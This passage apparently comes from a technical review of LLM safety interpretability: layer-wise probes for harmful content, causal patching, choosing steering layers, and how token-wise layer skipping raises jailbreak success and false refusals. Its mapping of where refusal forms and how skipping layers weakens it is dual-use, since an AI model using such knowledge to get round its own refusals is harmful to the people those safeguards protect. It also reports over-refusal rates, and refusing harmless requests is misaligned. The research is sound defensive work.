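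Shah and colleagues used the employment-scam probes for layers 12 to 24 to score five words: "sensitive", "information", "confidential", "client" and "files". Several words' scores fell in the middle of this range and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model may temporarily compress some signals, which then re-emerge in deeper layers.

Taken at face value, this is the pattern that Dong and colleagues need, since words from one category change in relevance with depth, and do not all follow the same curve. But the way the researchers scaled the scores could produce such curves artificially. In each layer, they set the lowest score in the prompt to 0 and the highest to 1:

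scaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose "client" has a raw score of 0.6 at both layer 12 and layer 18, and the lowest score at both layers is 0.2. If the highest score at layer 12 is 0.8, the normalised score for "client" is (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) ≈ 0.67. If another word raises the highest score to 1.0 at layer 18, the normalised score for "client" falls to (0.6 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.5, so its curve dips even though its raw score has not changed.

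The probes also read only what attention adds at each layer, not the full hidden state, which includes what earlier layers added. A dip in the curve could therefore mean that the layer contributed little, rather than that the model compressed information and later recovered it.

The probes also often respond to harmless words. Shah and colleagues report that "client" scored 0.83 in a sentence about a client's new puppy, and "confidential" scored 0.81 in one about a club's secret recipe. Both words are among the five in the depth comparison. At layer 16, "the" scored 0.94 on the weapons probe. The training description suggests that the probes learned from every token of a harmful prompt. If so, every "the" in such a prompt counted as an example of harm, which may explain the high score.

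The 55 probes reveal little about whether different kinds of harm are represented at different depths. Their accuracy averaged about 90% and hardly differed between categories at any layer, though it dipped for all of them at layer 2. This could mean that the categories share the same depth, or that the probes mostly learned the same distinction, between the style of the harmful prompts and that of the ordinary instructions. Their weights suggest the second explanation. At nearly every layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the weights, and probes for related harms were no more alike than probes for unrelated ones.

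Depth made a clearer difference on unfamiliar data. When Shah and colleagues combined the probes to detect harmful requests from another benchmark, accuracy was high at intermediate layers and fell towards the first and last layers. The same test on Qwen2-7B-Instruct gave lower accuracy that varied erratically between layers. The peak that Waldis and colleagues found in the first third of the model therefore does not fully apply to harmful requests. This is unsurprising, because a request can be harmful without containing any toxic words.

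### A probe that weights every cell of the grid

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, avoid choosing a layer in advance. One of their probes learns a weight for each token within each layer, then a weight for each layer. If α_i,ℓ is the weight of token i at layer ℓ and γ_ℓ is the weight of that layer, the probe bases its decision on

v = Σ_ℓ Σ_i γ_ℓ · α_i,ℓ · h_i,ℓ

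where h_i,ℓ is the hidden state in that cell. Because the token weights can differ between layers, the probe can rely on one word at layer 8 and another at layer 20.

Meyoyan and Del Corro used it to classify whole prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts with toxicity labels. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of toxic prompts a classifier catches with the share of prompts it flags that are toxic. With Llama-3.2-3B, the learned weights scored 80.5, compared with 73.5 for a version that pooled all tokens and layers by a fixed rule. With GPT-OSS-20B, the gain was smaller, from 77.4 to 79.2.

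Choosing which cells to read therefore helps, but the comparison does not show whether the gain comes from choosing tokens, choosing layers or both. The missing control is a probe that learns token weights but applies the same ones at every layer. If it performed equally well, there would be little reason to think that the informative tokens change with depth.

### Indirect effects by token group and layer

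All of these probes measure what researchers can read. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, tried to measure causes. They used pairs of prompts that differ in a few words, such as "Write a tutorial on how to make an bomb" and the same request for a book. They ran the harmful prompt, replaced part of the model's internal state with the corresponding part from the harmless run, and checked how far the prediction of the next token moved towards the harmless one. The indirect effect of a component M is

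IE(M) = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_replaced(M) − P_harmless|

where each pair of bars means the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the whole vocabulary. This distance runs from 0 to 2.

Suppose the harmless prompt gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8, "Sorry" 0.1 and all other words combined 0.1, while the harmful prompt gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The distance is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.2. If the replacement changes the harmful prompt's probabilities to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the distance falls to 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.0, so the indirect effect is 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2.

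In this example, the component contributed to a refusal. Ganguli and Moraffah interpret a positive effect as a contribution to harmful behaviour, but it only means that the component carries some of the difference between the two prompts. That difference may concern harm, refusal, or simply topic, since one prompt is about bombs and the other about books. Testing pairs of harmless prompts, such as one about a book and one about a cake, would show how much of the effect is unrelated to harm.

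To compare tokens, Ganguli and Moraffah divided each prompt into four equal parts and averaged the effects over many pairs, in six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

| Part of the prompt | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | None | Near zero | Low |
| Second quarter | Below 0.05 | Near zero | Low |
| Third quarter | Below 0.05 | Near zero | Low |
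| Final quarter | Low | Near zero | Highest |

An effect of 0.05 is very small when the distance can be as large as 2. Still, we would expect this pattern if information about the request enters at the words that carry it and later moves to the end of the prompt. The location of harmful information would then depend on both token and depth.

Ganguli and Moraffah suggest that the final quarter matters most because a prompt may end with a phrase that changes its meaning, such as "in a video game". A simpler explanation is the model's structure. The last row of the grid produces the next token, and near the top of the stack the other rows have only a few layers left to influence it. Any difference between two prompts, whether or not it concerns harm, must therefore reach the end of the prompt by the late layers. Consistent with this, replacing a single token in the final quarter had almost as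 large a peak effect as replacing the whole quarter.

The results for whole layers raise a more serious problem. For the bomb and book prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the indirect effect was 0.11 at layer 20, 0.26 at layer 22, 0.13 at layer 24 and −0.08 at layer 27, the last layer. According to the description, the researchers replaced all the hidden states at the layer. But if every hidden state at a layer comes from the harmless run, the layers above receive the same input as in that run, so they must make the same prediction. The indirect effect should equal the full initial distance at every layer and could never be negative.

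The experiment must therefore have worked differently. Perhaps it replaced only what each layer adds to the running total, or the states from the two runs did not match in position or scale. Until we know how it worked, the values are weak evidence about which layers cause harmful output, and the small early effects for the second and third quarters are even weaker evidence.

### What the studies compare

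The studies differ in what they measure and in whether they separate tokens at all.

| Study | What it measures | Differences in depth it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues; Uppaal and colleagues | Directions that separate toxic from non-toxic sentences | Between layers only |
| Waldis and colleagues | Toxicity scores that probes can predict | Between six kinds of toxicity, and between opening and continuation |
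| Shah and colleagues | Probe scores for harmful content | Between 55 kinds of harm, and between five words for one kind |
| Ganguli and Moraffah | Effects of swapping states between prompts | Between quarters of a prompt |

The evidence is strongest for differences between layers, although the layer that stands out depends on the method. The evidence for differences between kinds of toxicity is moderate. In Waldis and colleagues' data, identity attacks and sexually explicit language peak at different layers, but both peaks are in the lower part of the model. None of these studies tests whether two toxic texts of the same kind have different best layers.

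The most convincing result about tokens is the delay between opening and continuation, but it concerns two large groups of tokens. The evidence that single tokens within a response differ is limited to five words and one harm category, and the scaling method can create the pattern by itself. Dong and colleagues' claim remains plausible, but these measurements only suggest it and do not test it.

Toxicity scores usually apply to whole texts, but *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) uses them to label individual tokens. It scores a model's continuation with a toxicity classifier, removes or masks one token, and scores the text again. A token counts as toxic if the score falls sharply without it, for example from 0.9 to 0.3. Researchers could train a probe on these labels at every layer to find the depth at which each toxic token stands out most. The paper collects hidden states for these tokens,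 but only from the final layer.

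## Does the best layer for steering differ between inputs?

The studies of toxic representations left open whether the best layer for steering differs between two texts of the same kind. Researchers can test this by steering a model at each layer in turn, for every input, and seeing which layer works best.

### Steering at a fixed layer

The standard way to build a steering vector is contrastive activation addition (CAA). Researchers collect pairs of texts, one that shows a desired behaviour and one that shows its opposite, and average the difference between their hidden states at layer ℓ. They then add this average, v_ℓ, to the hidden state of the last token:

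h̃_ℓ = h_ℓ + α · v_ℓ

The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Most methods use the same layer for every input. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried every layer of two chat models and found that the best layer was "remarkably consistent" across datasets. They chose layer 13 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

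Steering at a badly chosen layer can be worse than not steering at all. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards conscientiousness. Steering at layer 15 helped, steering at early layers did almost nothing, and steering at some other layers made the model less likely to give the desired answer. In other models the layer hardly matters. Over six persona tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the desired answer an average probability of 85.2% without steering, 85.6% with steering at a random layer, and at most 85.9% with any of the tested rules for choosing one layer.

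### A model with four possible inputs

In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) argue that the best layer to steer depends on the input. They first prove this is possible by constructing a tiny model that reads one of four tokens and represents it as two numbers, a and b. Layer 1 contains the token's embedding, and layer 2 replaces any negative number in it with zero.

| Token | (a, b) at layer 1 | (a, b) at layer 2 |
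|---|---|---|
| t₁ | (1, −32) | (1, 0) |
| t₂ | (1, 16) | (1, 16) |
| t₃ | (0, −8) | (0, 0) |
| t₄ | (0, 16) | (0, 16) |

A score u measures how desirable the model's behaviour is. In terms of the numbers at layer 2, it simplifies to

u = 2a − 1 − c(b)

where c(b) is a cost that rises from 0 at b = 0 to 3 at b = 4, stays at 3 until b = 12, and then falls steadily, to 0 at b = 16 and −3 at b = 20.

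Gadgil and colleagues build the steering vectors from desired examples that are half t₁ and half t₂, and undesired examples that are three quarters t₃ and one quarter t₄. At layer 1, the desired examples average (1, −8) and the undesired ones (0, −2), so the steering vector is the difference, (1, −6). At layer 2, the averages are (1, 8) and (0, 4), which gives (1, 4). Both vectors raise a by 1, but b falls at layer 1 and rises at layer 2.

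For t₁, steering at layer 1 gives (2, −38), which layer 2 turns into (2, 0), so u = 4 − 1 − 0 = 3. Steering at layer 2 gives (2, 4), so u = 4 − 1 − 3 = 0. For t₂, steering at layer 1 gives (2, 10) and a score of 0, while steering at layer 2 gives (2, 20) and a score of 6.

| Token | No steering | Steering at layer 1 | Steering at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| t₂ | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| t₃ | −1 | 1 | −2 |
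| t₄ | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

Layer 2 is the best fixed layer, but it makes t₁ and t₃ worse. Choosing the better layer for each token would raise the average to 3.5. In this example, the best layer differs between tokens because the penalty rises and then falls. If u were linear in a and b, the same layer would be best for all four tokens.

Each of the four tokens in this model is a complete input, so the proof is about variation between inputs. It does not show whether the best layer can change within a response.

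### Choosing the best layer in hindsight

To see whether this happens in real models, Gadgil and colleagues steered the two models that Tan and colleagues had used. They tested 13 behaviours, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions for each. The behaviours include narcissism, openness, utilitarian beliefs and willingness to accept a new goal, but not toxicity.

They measured steerability, a metric from Tan and colleagues. For each question, they recorded the log-probability of the desired answer minus that of the other answer at seven values of α from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to these differences against α. A slope of 1.5 means that raising α by 1 multiplies the odds of the desired answer by about 4.5. A negative slope means that raising α lowers those odds, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

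| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 40 |
| Average distance between a question's best layer and the fixed layer | 3.8 layers | 6.5 layers |
| Gain in steerability from using each question's best layer | 55% | 86% |

The fixed layer was the one with the highest average steerability for the behaviour. These gains are for an oracle, which chooses the layer for each question after the results for every layer are known. An oracle can never do worse than the fixed layer, because the fixed layer is one of its options. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) analyses the same problem in systems that choose between language models. It points out that a real system must choose before the outcome is known, and that taking the maximum of noisy estimates exaggerates what such a choice could achieve.

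Suppose all 32 layers of a model work equally well, with a true steerability of 1, but chance differences in wording add noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each measurement. The highest of 32 independent measurements is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.62. The oracle would therefore show a spurious gain of 62%, and the apparent best layer would vary between questions. The best fixed layer's score is exaggerated much less because it is an average over questions. With 400 questions, the standard deviation of each layer's average falls to 0.015 and the exaggeration to about 3%.

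Choosing the option that scores best can greatly overstate its advantage. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examined a process in which a language model proposes rewrites and keeps the one that scores best. When 16 test items decided the winner, its advantage on new items was only 1 to 51% of its advantage on those 16. The oracle in *Where to Steer* picks each layer from a single question, so its measured advantage may also be overstated.

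However, chance alone does not explain where the best layers fall. On average they lie 3.8 layers from the fixed layer, 13, but they would lie about eight layers away if they were spread evenly over Llama's 32 layers, so layers near the fixed one do tend to work better. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar effects, which would make the exaggeration smaller than in the example. The oracle gain is best read as an upper limit on what choosing one layer per question could achieve with these vectors.

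### Predicting the layer from the prompt

A fairer test is to choose the layer before steering. Gadgil and colleagues converted each prompt into an embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning, and trained a small neural network to predict the best layer from the embedding. For each behaviour, they used 40% of the questions for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing.

| | Fixed layer | Predicted layer | Gain |
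|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, L2S | 2.098 | 2.363 | 13% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, CAA | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, L2S | 1.888 | 2.071 | 10% |

With the standard CAA vector, the layer predictor achieved roughly a third of the oracle gain on Llama and a seventh on Qwen. Some of the missing gain may be real but hard to predict from 400 training questions, and some was probably never available. Adapting the vector to each input also helped more than adapting the layer. On Llama, L2S (Learn to Steer), which computes a different steering vector for each input, reached 2.098 at a fixed layer, compared with 1.502 for CAA at a predicted layer.

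The predictor still improved steerability when Gadgil and colleagues added instructions telling the model to adopt or reject the behaviour. With CAA, the improvement over the fixed layer was 12 to 47%. The predictor had not seen such instructions in training, so what it learned must carry over between prompts.

On average, each question's second- and third-best layers also beat the fixed one, so the predictor did not need to find the exact best layer. Gadgil and colleagues retrained it to predict whichever of each question's top two or three layers was most often best across the dataset. For Llama, the top-three version reduced the number of layers in the training labels from about 24 per behaviour to 15, and steerability rose slightly, from 1.502 to 1.538. At least some of the original variety in best layers was therefore unnecessary.

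### Does the layer depend on the question or on the answer?

In these datasets, the desired answer can be "Yes" or "No", and its label can be A or B. Tan and colleagues found that models are often easier to steer towards one answer or label than the other, even with vectors built from balanced answers. On many datasets, this difference explained much of the variation in steerability between questions.

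This bias can inflate an oracle's score. If steering at layer 10 always favours "Yes" and steering at layer 20 always favours "No", neither layer affects the intended behaviour, and both have an average effect of zero on a balanced dataset. An oracle would still score well by choosing layer 10 when the desired answer is "Yes" and layer 20 otherwise. A predictor could learn to do the same if the prompt reveals which answer is desired.

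Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, tested how much of the benefit this accounts for. They steered two 8-billion-parameter models at three layers at once, using yes-or-no questions about six traits such as conscientiousness and Christian belief. One method ranked the layers separately for each question. A simpler method predicted whether the desired answer was "Yes" or "No" and used one fixed set of three layers for each answer. The table gives the average rise in the probability of the desired answer, in percentage points, excluding questions where the model was already almost certain of it.

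| How the three layers are chosen | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One set for all questions | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| One set for each predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| A predicted ranking for each question | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Best set for each question in hindsight | 32.5 | 21.7 |

On Llama, steering with two sets of layers worked as well as ranking the layers separately for each question. On Aya it worked clearly better, although those results come from only 8 to 32 questions per trait. Most of the practical benefit came from knowing the desired answer.

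Nelwan and Wicaksono also steered each question at the best layers for a different question. For the trait of wanting to maximise one's impact on the world, steering at a question's own best layers raised the probability on Llama by 33 points. Steering at the best layers for a question with the same desired answer raised it by 30 points, and at those for a question with the opposite desired answer, by 13 points.

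For all six traits in both models, steering worked better with a question's own best layers than with those of another question with the same answer. The borrowed layers could never do better, because a question's own layers are by definition the best of all 4,960 sets for that question. Nelwan and Wicaksono nonetheless conclude that the best layers depend on the question and that the oracle's advantage is not a selection effect. A more informative test would choose the layers on one wording of a question and evaluate them on a paraphrase.

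### Results for safety

Longer responses avoid the problem of "Yes" and "No". Gadgil and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that pairs each prompt with two responses labelled for safety, and kept cases where only one response was safe. Steerability here measures how strongly steering shifts probability from the unsafe response to the safe one. They also tested Qwen3-32B, a larger model with 64 layers.

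| Model and vector | Steerability, fixed → predicted layer | Prompts steered in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA | −0.045 → 0.857 | 47.7 → 55.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, L2S | −0.059 → 0.328 | 43.6 → 47.3% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, CAA | 5.044 → 5.982 | 66.7 → 69.0% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, L2S | 5.147 → 6.378 | 68.8 → 69.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, CAA | 0.195 → 0.814 | 52.8 → 54.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, L2S | 0.342 → 0.432 | 50.7 → 52.4% |

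Average steerability rose in every row, but the share of prompts steered in the right direction rose much less. In five of the six rows, the margins of error for that share overlap. The higher averages must therefore come largely from stronger effects on some prompts. On Llama, steering at the fixed layer had no measurable effect on average, so the predictor's improvement there is relative to a method that did not work.

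The predictor found the exact best layer for about 40% of the safety prompts in the two smaller models. The score measures safety indirectly, by comparing the probabilities of two responses that the dataset supplies. Gadgil and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate the text that the smaller models wrote for fluency, repetition and coherence, but not for safety.

On the multiple-choice questions, the predictor raised Qwen3-32B's steerability with CAA from 0.229 to 0.985, a much larger gain than in the smaller models. But L2S, which varies the vector with the input, reached 0.873 at a fixed layer and 0.982 with predicted layers. Varying the vector therefore added nothing once the layer varied with the input. This suggests that the two adaptations partly correct the same weakness, which is that a single vector at a single layer suits few inputs.

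### Best layers by task and model

The best fixed layer also depends on the task and the model. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) compared layers for four tasks in three models. It steered with the part of the CAA vector that lies along "flat" directions, in which small changes have little effect on the model's predictions. The best layer was the one where steering pushed the fewest inputs the wrong way.

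| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful replies to provocative prompts (toxicity) | 10 | 20 | 21 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Correcting misconceptions (sycophancy) | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| Positive sentiment | 21 | 16 | 15 |

The best layer for toxicity is earlier than the best layer for refusal in Qwen, but later in Llama and Mistral. A rule such as "refusal is early and toxicity is late" would therefore fail for Qwen.

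Azizi and colleagues located the best layers only roughly, because they tested just three layers for each task in each model. For toxicity, they tested 10, 16 and 22 in Qwen, 10, 12 and 20 in Llama, and 8, 15 and 21 in Mistral. Llama's best layer could be one they didn't test, such as 17 or 25. There is no reliable figure for how much better the best layer did than the other two. They also measured toxicity narrowly, judging each reply only by the probabilities for its first token and counting openings such as "I" or "They" as respectful.

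### One layer for the whole response

All of these experiments keep the steering layer fixed throughout a response. *Where to Steer* uses the prompt to select a layer before generation begins, and Azizi and colleagues vary the layer only by task and model. If the best layer changed halfway through a response, neither approach could detect or use the change. Detecting it would require experiments that vary the layers for individual tokens, as studies of layer skipping do.

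Methods that adapt to each token usually steer at a fixed layer. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), for example, selects which tokens to steer away from toxicity, but always steers at the same middle layer.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, come closer to varying both. At every steered layer, a classifier estimates how much the current token's hidden state resembles those from toxic text, and gives it a value g between 0 and 1. The new hidden state is

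h′ = (1 − g) · h + g · steered(h)

One token can therefore receive most of its steering at layer 8 and another at layer 20. However, the method adjusts the strength at every steered layer rather than choosing one layer for each token. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained the classifiers on averages over whole sentences, because they had no labels for which tokens were toxic.

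## Does a layer's effect on safety depend on which tokens pass through it?

Some models save computation by skipping different layers for different tokens, so they can be used to test whether a layer matters for some tokens and not others. In *SafeDepth*, Nizhang Li and Ian Harris tested how this skipping affects safety, then trained a model to skip layers more safely.

### How a model skips layers for single tokens

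*AVERT* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes layer-skipping methods that use the same layers for many tokens from token-wise methods, which choose layers separately for each token. In the paper's example, a 32-layer model with a budget of half its layers could run 12 layers for one token and 20 for another.

Li and Harris studied two token-wise systems built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) introduced the first, FlexiDepth. It always runs layers 1–16. At each later layer, a small network called a router computes a score g between 0 and 1 from the token's hidden state. If g is above a threshold, the token goes through the layer. Otherwise it goes through an adapter, a much smaller network that converts the hidden state into a form that later layers can use. The skipped layer still stores the information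 about this token that later tokens use in attention.

Llama's own weights stay fixed, and training changes only the routers and adapters. It minimises the usual next-token prediction loss plus a penalty for using layers:

penalty = α · average over tokens of (Σ_ℓ g_ℓ)²

The constant α sets how strongly training favours skipping. If one token's scores add up to 4 and another's to 12, the average of the squared totals is (16 + 144)/2 = 80. If both add up to 8, it is 64. Uneven depth therefore carries a larger penalty for the same total, and training produces it only where it improves predictions enough to outweigh that penalty.

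FlexiDepth used an average of 22 layers per token to copy a paragraph, 29 to summarise one and 30 to continue one. Its average score on six benchmarks matched or slightly exceeded the original model's, but none of the benchmarks measured safety. It did not run faster, because handling tokens on different paths offset the time saved by skipping layers.

The second system, from *DiffSkip* (2025) by Luo, Wang and Yan, always runs attention and can skip only the MLP. The routing decision depends on how much the attention step changed the token's hidden state, since this change tends to resemble what the MLP would add.

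### What skipping does to safety

Li and Harris gave the original Llama model and both skipping models the same harmful requests, and used the WildGuard classifier to judge the complete answers. On WildJailbreak, which includes harmful requests disguised by jailbreak text, the share of unsafe answers rose from 8.33% with the original model to 41.67% with FlexiDepth and 31.25% with DiffSkip. On a separate set of jailbreak attacks, it rose from 4.5% to 41% with FlexiDepth and 34.5% with DiffSkip.

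The skipping models refused harmless requests more often on one benchmark and less often on another. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, false refusals rose from 4.4% to 12% with both models. On harmless WildJailbreak prompts, false refusals fell from 21.88% to 5.47% with FlexiDepth and 7.81% with DiffSkip. Part of the original model's safety on WildJailbreak may therefore come from refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak.

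Another reason DiffSkip's safety rates are hard to interpret is that about 92% of its WildJailbreak answers fell into repetitive loops, and the average answer nearly reached the 1,024-token limit.

When these models skip a layer, they replace it with an adapter, which Luo and colleagues trained on general instruction data. The loss of safety could therefore come from the missing layer or from an adapter that never learned to handle harmful requests. The restoration experiments below have the same ambiguity, because restoring a layer also removes its adapter.

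### Restoring layers for the prompt or for the answer

Li and Harris then made FlexiDepth run all the layers it would otherwise skip, while it processed the prompt, while it generated the answer, or during both.

| Layers restored for | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Prompt only | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
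| Answer only | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

On the two other harmful-request benchmarks, restoring layers for the prompt also produced fewer unsafe answers than restoring them for the answer, and all the rates were below 3%.

The 41.67% may come from a different set of WildJailbreak prompts, because it fits 40 unsafe answers out of 96, while the other three rates fit 24, 91 and 19 out of 250. The exact size of the drop from 41.67% is therefore uncertain. This does not affect the comparison between restoring the prompt and restoring the answer, which differ by 67 unsafe answers if both used 250 prompts.

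At least some of this difference comes from how models generate text. The model predicts the first word of the answer at the last prompt token, so restoring layers only for the answer cannot change whether it opens with "Sure" or "I cannot". It can only redirect the answer once it has begun. Restoring layers for the last prompt token alone would show how much of the benefit comes from that token, but Li and Harris restored them for the whole prompt.

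Restoring the skipped layers for only the prompt more than doubled false refusals on XSTest, so some of the added safety came from refusing more requests in general. But restoring them for both prompt and answer reduced false refusals to 7.2%. Perhaps prompt processing and answer generation work less well together when only one skips layers, since the original model runs every layer in both and FlexiDepth learned to skip in both.

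### Restoring one layer at a time

The previous experiment restored up to 16 layers at once. Li and Harris next restored only one of layers 17 to 32 and left FlexiDepth's other routing decisions unchanged. Without restoration, FlexiDepth gave unsafe answers 50.0% of the time on the WildJailbreak prompts used in this test.

| Layer restored | Phase | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Prompt | 21.9% |
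| 18 | Answer | 50.0% |
| 18 | Both | 21.9% |
| 20 | Prompt | 21.9% |
| 23 | Prompt | 46.9% |
| 32 | Prompt | 50.0% |

Layer 18 is the clearest case of a layer's effect depending on which tokens pass through it. Restoring it for prompt tokens more than halved the rate of unsafe answers, while restoring it for answer tokens did not change the rate.

All these percentages are multiples of 1/32, so the test may have used as few as 32 prompts. In that case, the drop from 50.0% to 21.9% would be from 16 unsafe answers to 7. Layers 18 and 20 also stand out among 16 candidate layers, so their measured effects probably overstate the true ones.

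Li and Harris describe the restorations as equal in size because each adds one layer, but restoring a layer changes only the tokens that would have skipped it, and the number of those tokens differs between layers. In the text-generation and arithmetic tasks that Luo and colleagues examined, more tokens passed through the first and last of FlexiDepth's skippable layers than through those in between. Restoring layer 32 might therefore have no effect because most tokens already pass through it. This cannot explain why restoring layer 18 had a large effect, since that layer is also near the edge of the range.

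### Recognising harm without refusing

A layer could affect safety by helping the model recognise a harmful request or by turning that recognition into a refusal. To separate the two, Li and Harris trained a probe at each layer on the hidden state of the last prompt token. At layer 16 the probe reached an AUROC of 0.946, so it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 95% of the time.

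Yet the model often failed to refuse prompts it had recognised as harmful. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 classified the prompt as harmful, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

Li and Harris then changed whether the model ran a single later layer during prefill. They counted a change in safety only if two judges agreed. Skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six combinations of prompt and layer, while 170 refusals remained refusals. Running a previously skipped layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal. A later layer can therefore change the outcome even when an earlier layer already contains the danger signal, but it rarely did in this test.

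This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the last token of the instruction mainly reflects harmfulness, while the last token of the whole prompt reflects refusal. Among the neighbouring positions they checked, only the last instruction token showed the harmfulness pattern. The harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly unrelated in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

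Steering along either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, so the strongest evidence that the two directions differ is the test in which the model had to say whether a request could cause harm. A reader objected that answering "No" in that test is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that their refusal direction may encode producing refusal words more than a general decision to decline.

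They began looking at the end of the prompt because models refused much less when the formatting tokens after the instruction were missing. *SafeDepth* does not test this. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also finds less refusal without these tokens, but attributes the drop to the unfamiliar input format, which can disrupt a model even if its refusal signals remain. Those signals were still strongest on the formatting tokens.

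The tokens that matter for refusal may also change with depth. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for small changes to hidden states that restore refusal, and found that these changes mostly involved instruction tokens in early layers and shifted towards formatting tokens in middle layers.

### Where and when refusal appears

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured recognition and refusal in 18 pairs of models, each pair consisting of a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. They used early-exit readout to measure how strongly a hidden state favours words of refusal over words of compliance:

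R(h) = ln( P(refusal words) / P(compliance words) )

A component "writes" refusal if adding its output raises R. Suppose refusal words have a probability of 0.2 and compliance words 0.6 before an MLP acts, and the MLP swaps the two probabilities. R rises from −1.10 to 1.10, so the MLP has written 2.20. Weng and colleagues subtracted the average change in R for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, which removes any general tendency to write refusal words.

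Harmfulness was easiest to read from the output of attention, especially in early layers, and was already readable in the base models. Instruction training did not consistently make harmfulness easier to read, but it increased the refusal signal from MLPs in all 18 pairs. The last quarter of the layers produced a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive refusal signal before instruction training and 64% after.

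Weng and colleagues used the same readout before and after training, so its bias towards late layers would not by itself explain the rise. However, the inputs differed because only the instruction-trained models received chat formatting. With identical inputs, MLPs still wrote a stronger refusal signal after training in all six model pairs tested, but the depths at which this happened varied between models.

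The position in the text also mattered. Six of the models could reason in writing before they answered. Harmfulness remained readable throughout their reasoning, but the MLPs wrote little refusal a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through it. The median rose to 16.8 at the position that predicts the first word of the answer, compared with 13.9 when the models answered without reasoning first. The same late layers can therefore write strong refusal at one token and almost none at another.

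*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the relation between the harmfulness and refusal directions also changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two were most alike around layer 12 and least alike in the late layers. The paper also found that a model can recognise harmful content while writing it, even if it failed to recognise the request as harmful. A probe may simply be detecting the harmful text, which is in the context by then. Still, information about harm can be weak at the end of the prompt and strong a few tokens later.

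Individual refusal words can also become the top prediction at different depths. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tracked 17 refusals with early-exit readout. "Sorry" first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23 every time. In nine of ten refusals shown in detail, the word that begins the actual refusal, such as "cannot", first did so between layers 19 and 27. The paper cautions that this does not show where the decision to refuse occurs. As with insults, the refusal may be determined before its wording is.

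### How SafeDepth traces an unsafe answer to a token

*SafeDepth* describes a system of the same name that can skip any of Llama's 32 layers. Its router runs or skips a layer for each token based on the token's hidden state, the layer number and whether the token belongs to the prompt or the answer. As in FlexiDepth, tokens that skip a layer go through an adapter and remain available to later tokens.

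Li and Harris first trained the adapters to imitate the full layers. They then trained the router and adapters together to save computation while keeping the model's predictions close to those of the original. Finally, they trained only the router, based on how safe the model's complete answers were.

An unsafe answer does not indicate which of thousands of routing decisions caused it. A 100-token prompt involves 3,200 decisions in a 32-layer model, and testing each one would require 3,200 new answers. Li and Harris therefore search in two steps:

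1. They reverse the decisions at one layer for all prompt tokens, so that tokens that ran the layer now skip it and vice versa, and generate a new answer. They keep the layers where this makes the answer safe.
2. At each of those layers, they restore the original decisions, reverse them for one token at a time, and generate an answer after each change.

This requires 32 answers to test the layers and another 100 for each layer that passes. A change counts as successful only if the answer is safe, complete and not degenerate. If no single change works, Li and Harris test a limited number of combinations and keep successful ones as a group.

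The router then learns to favour the successful changes. If S is the router's score for a change, the main part of the loss is

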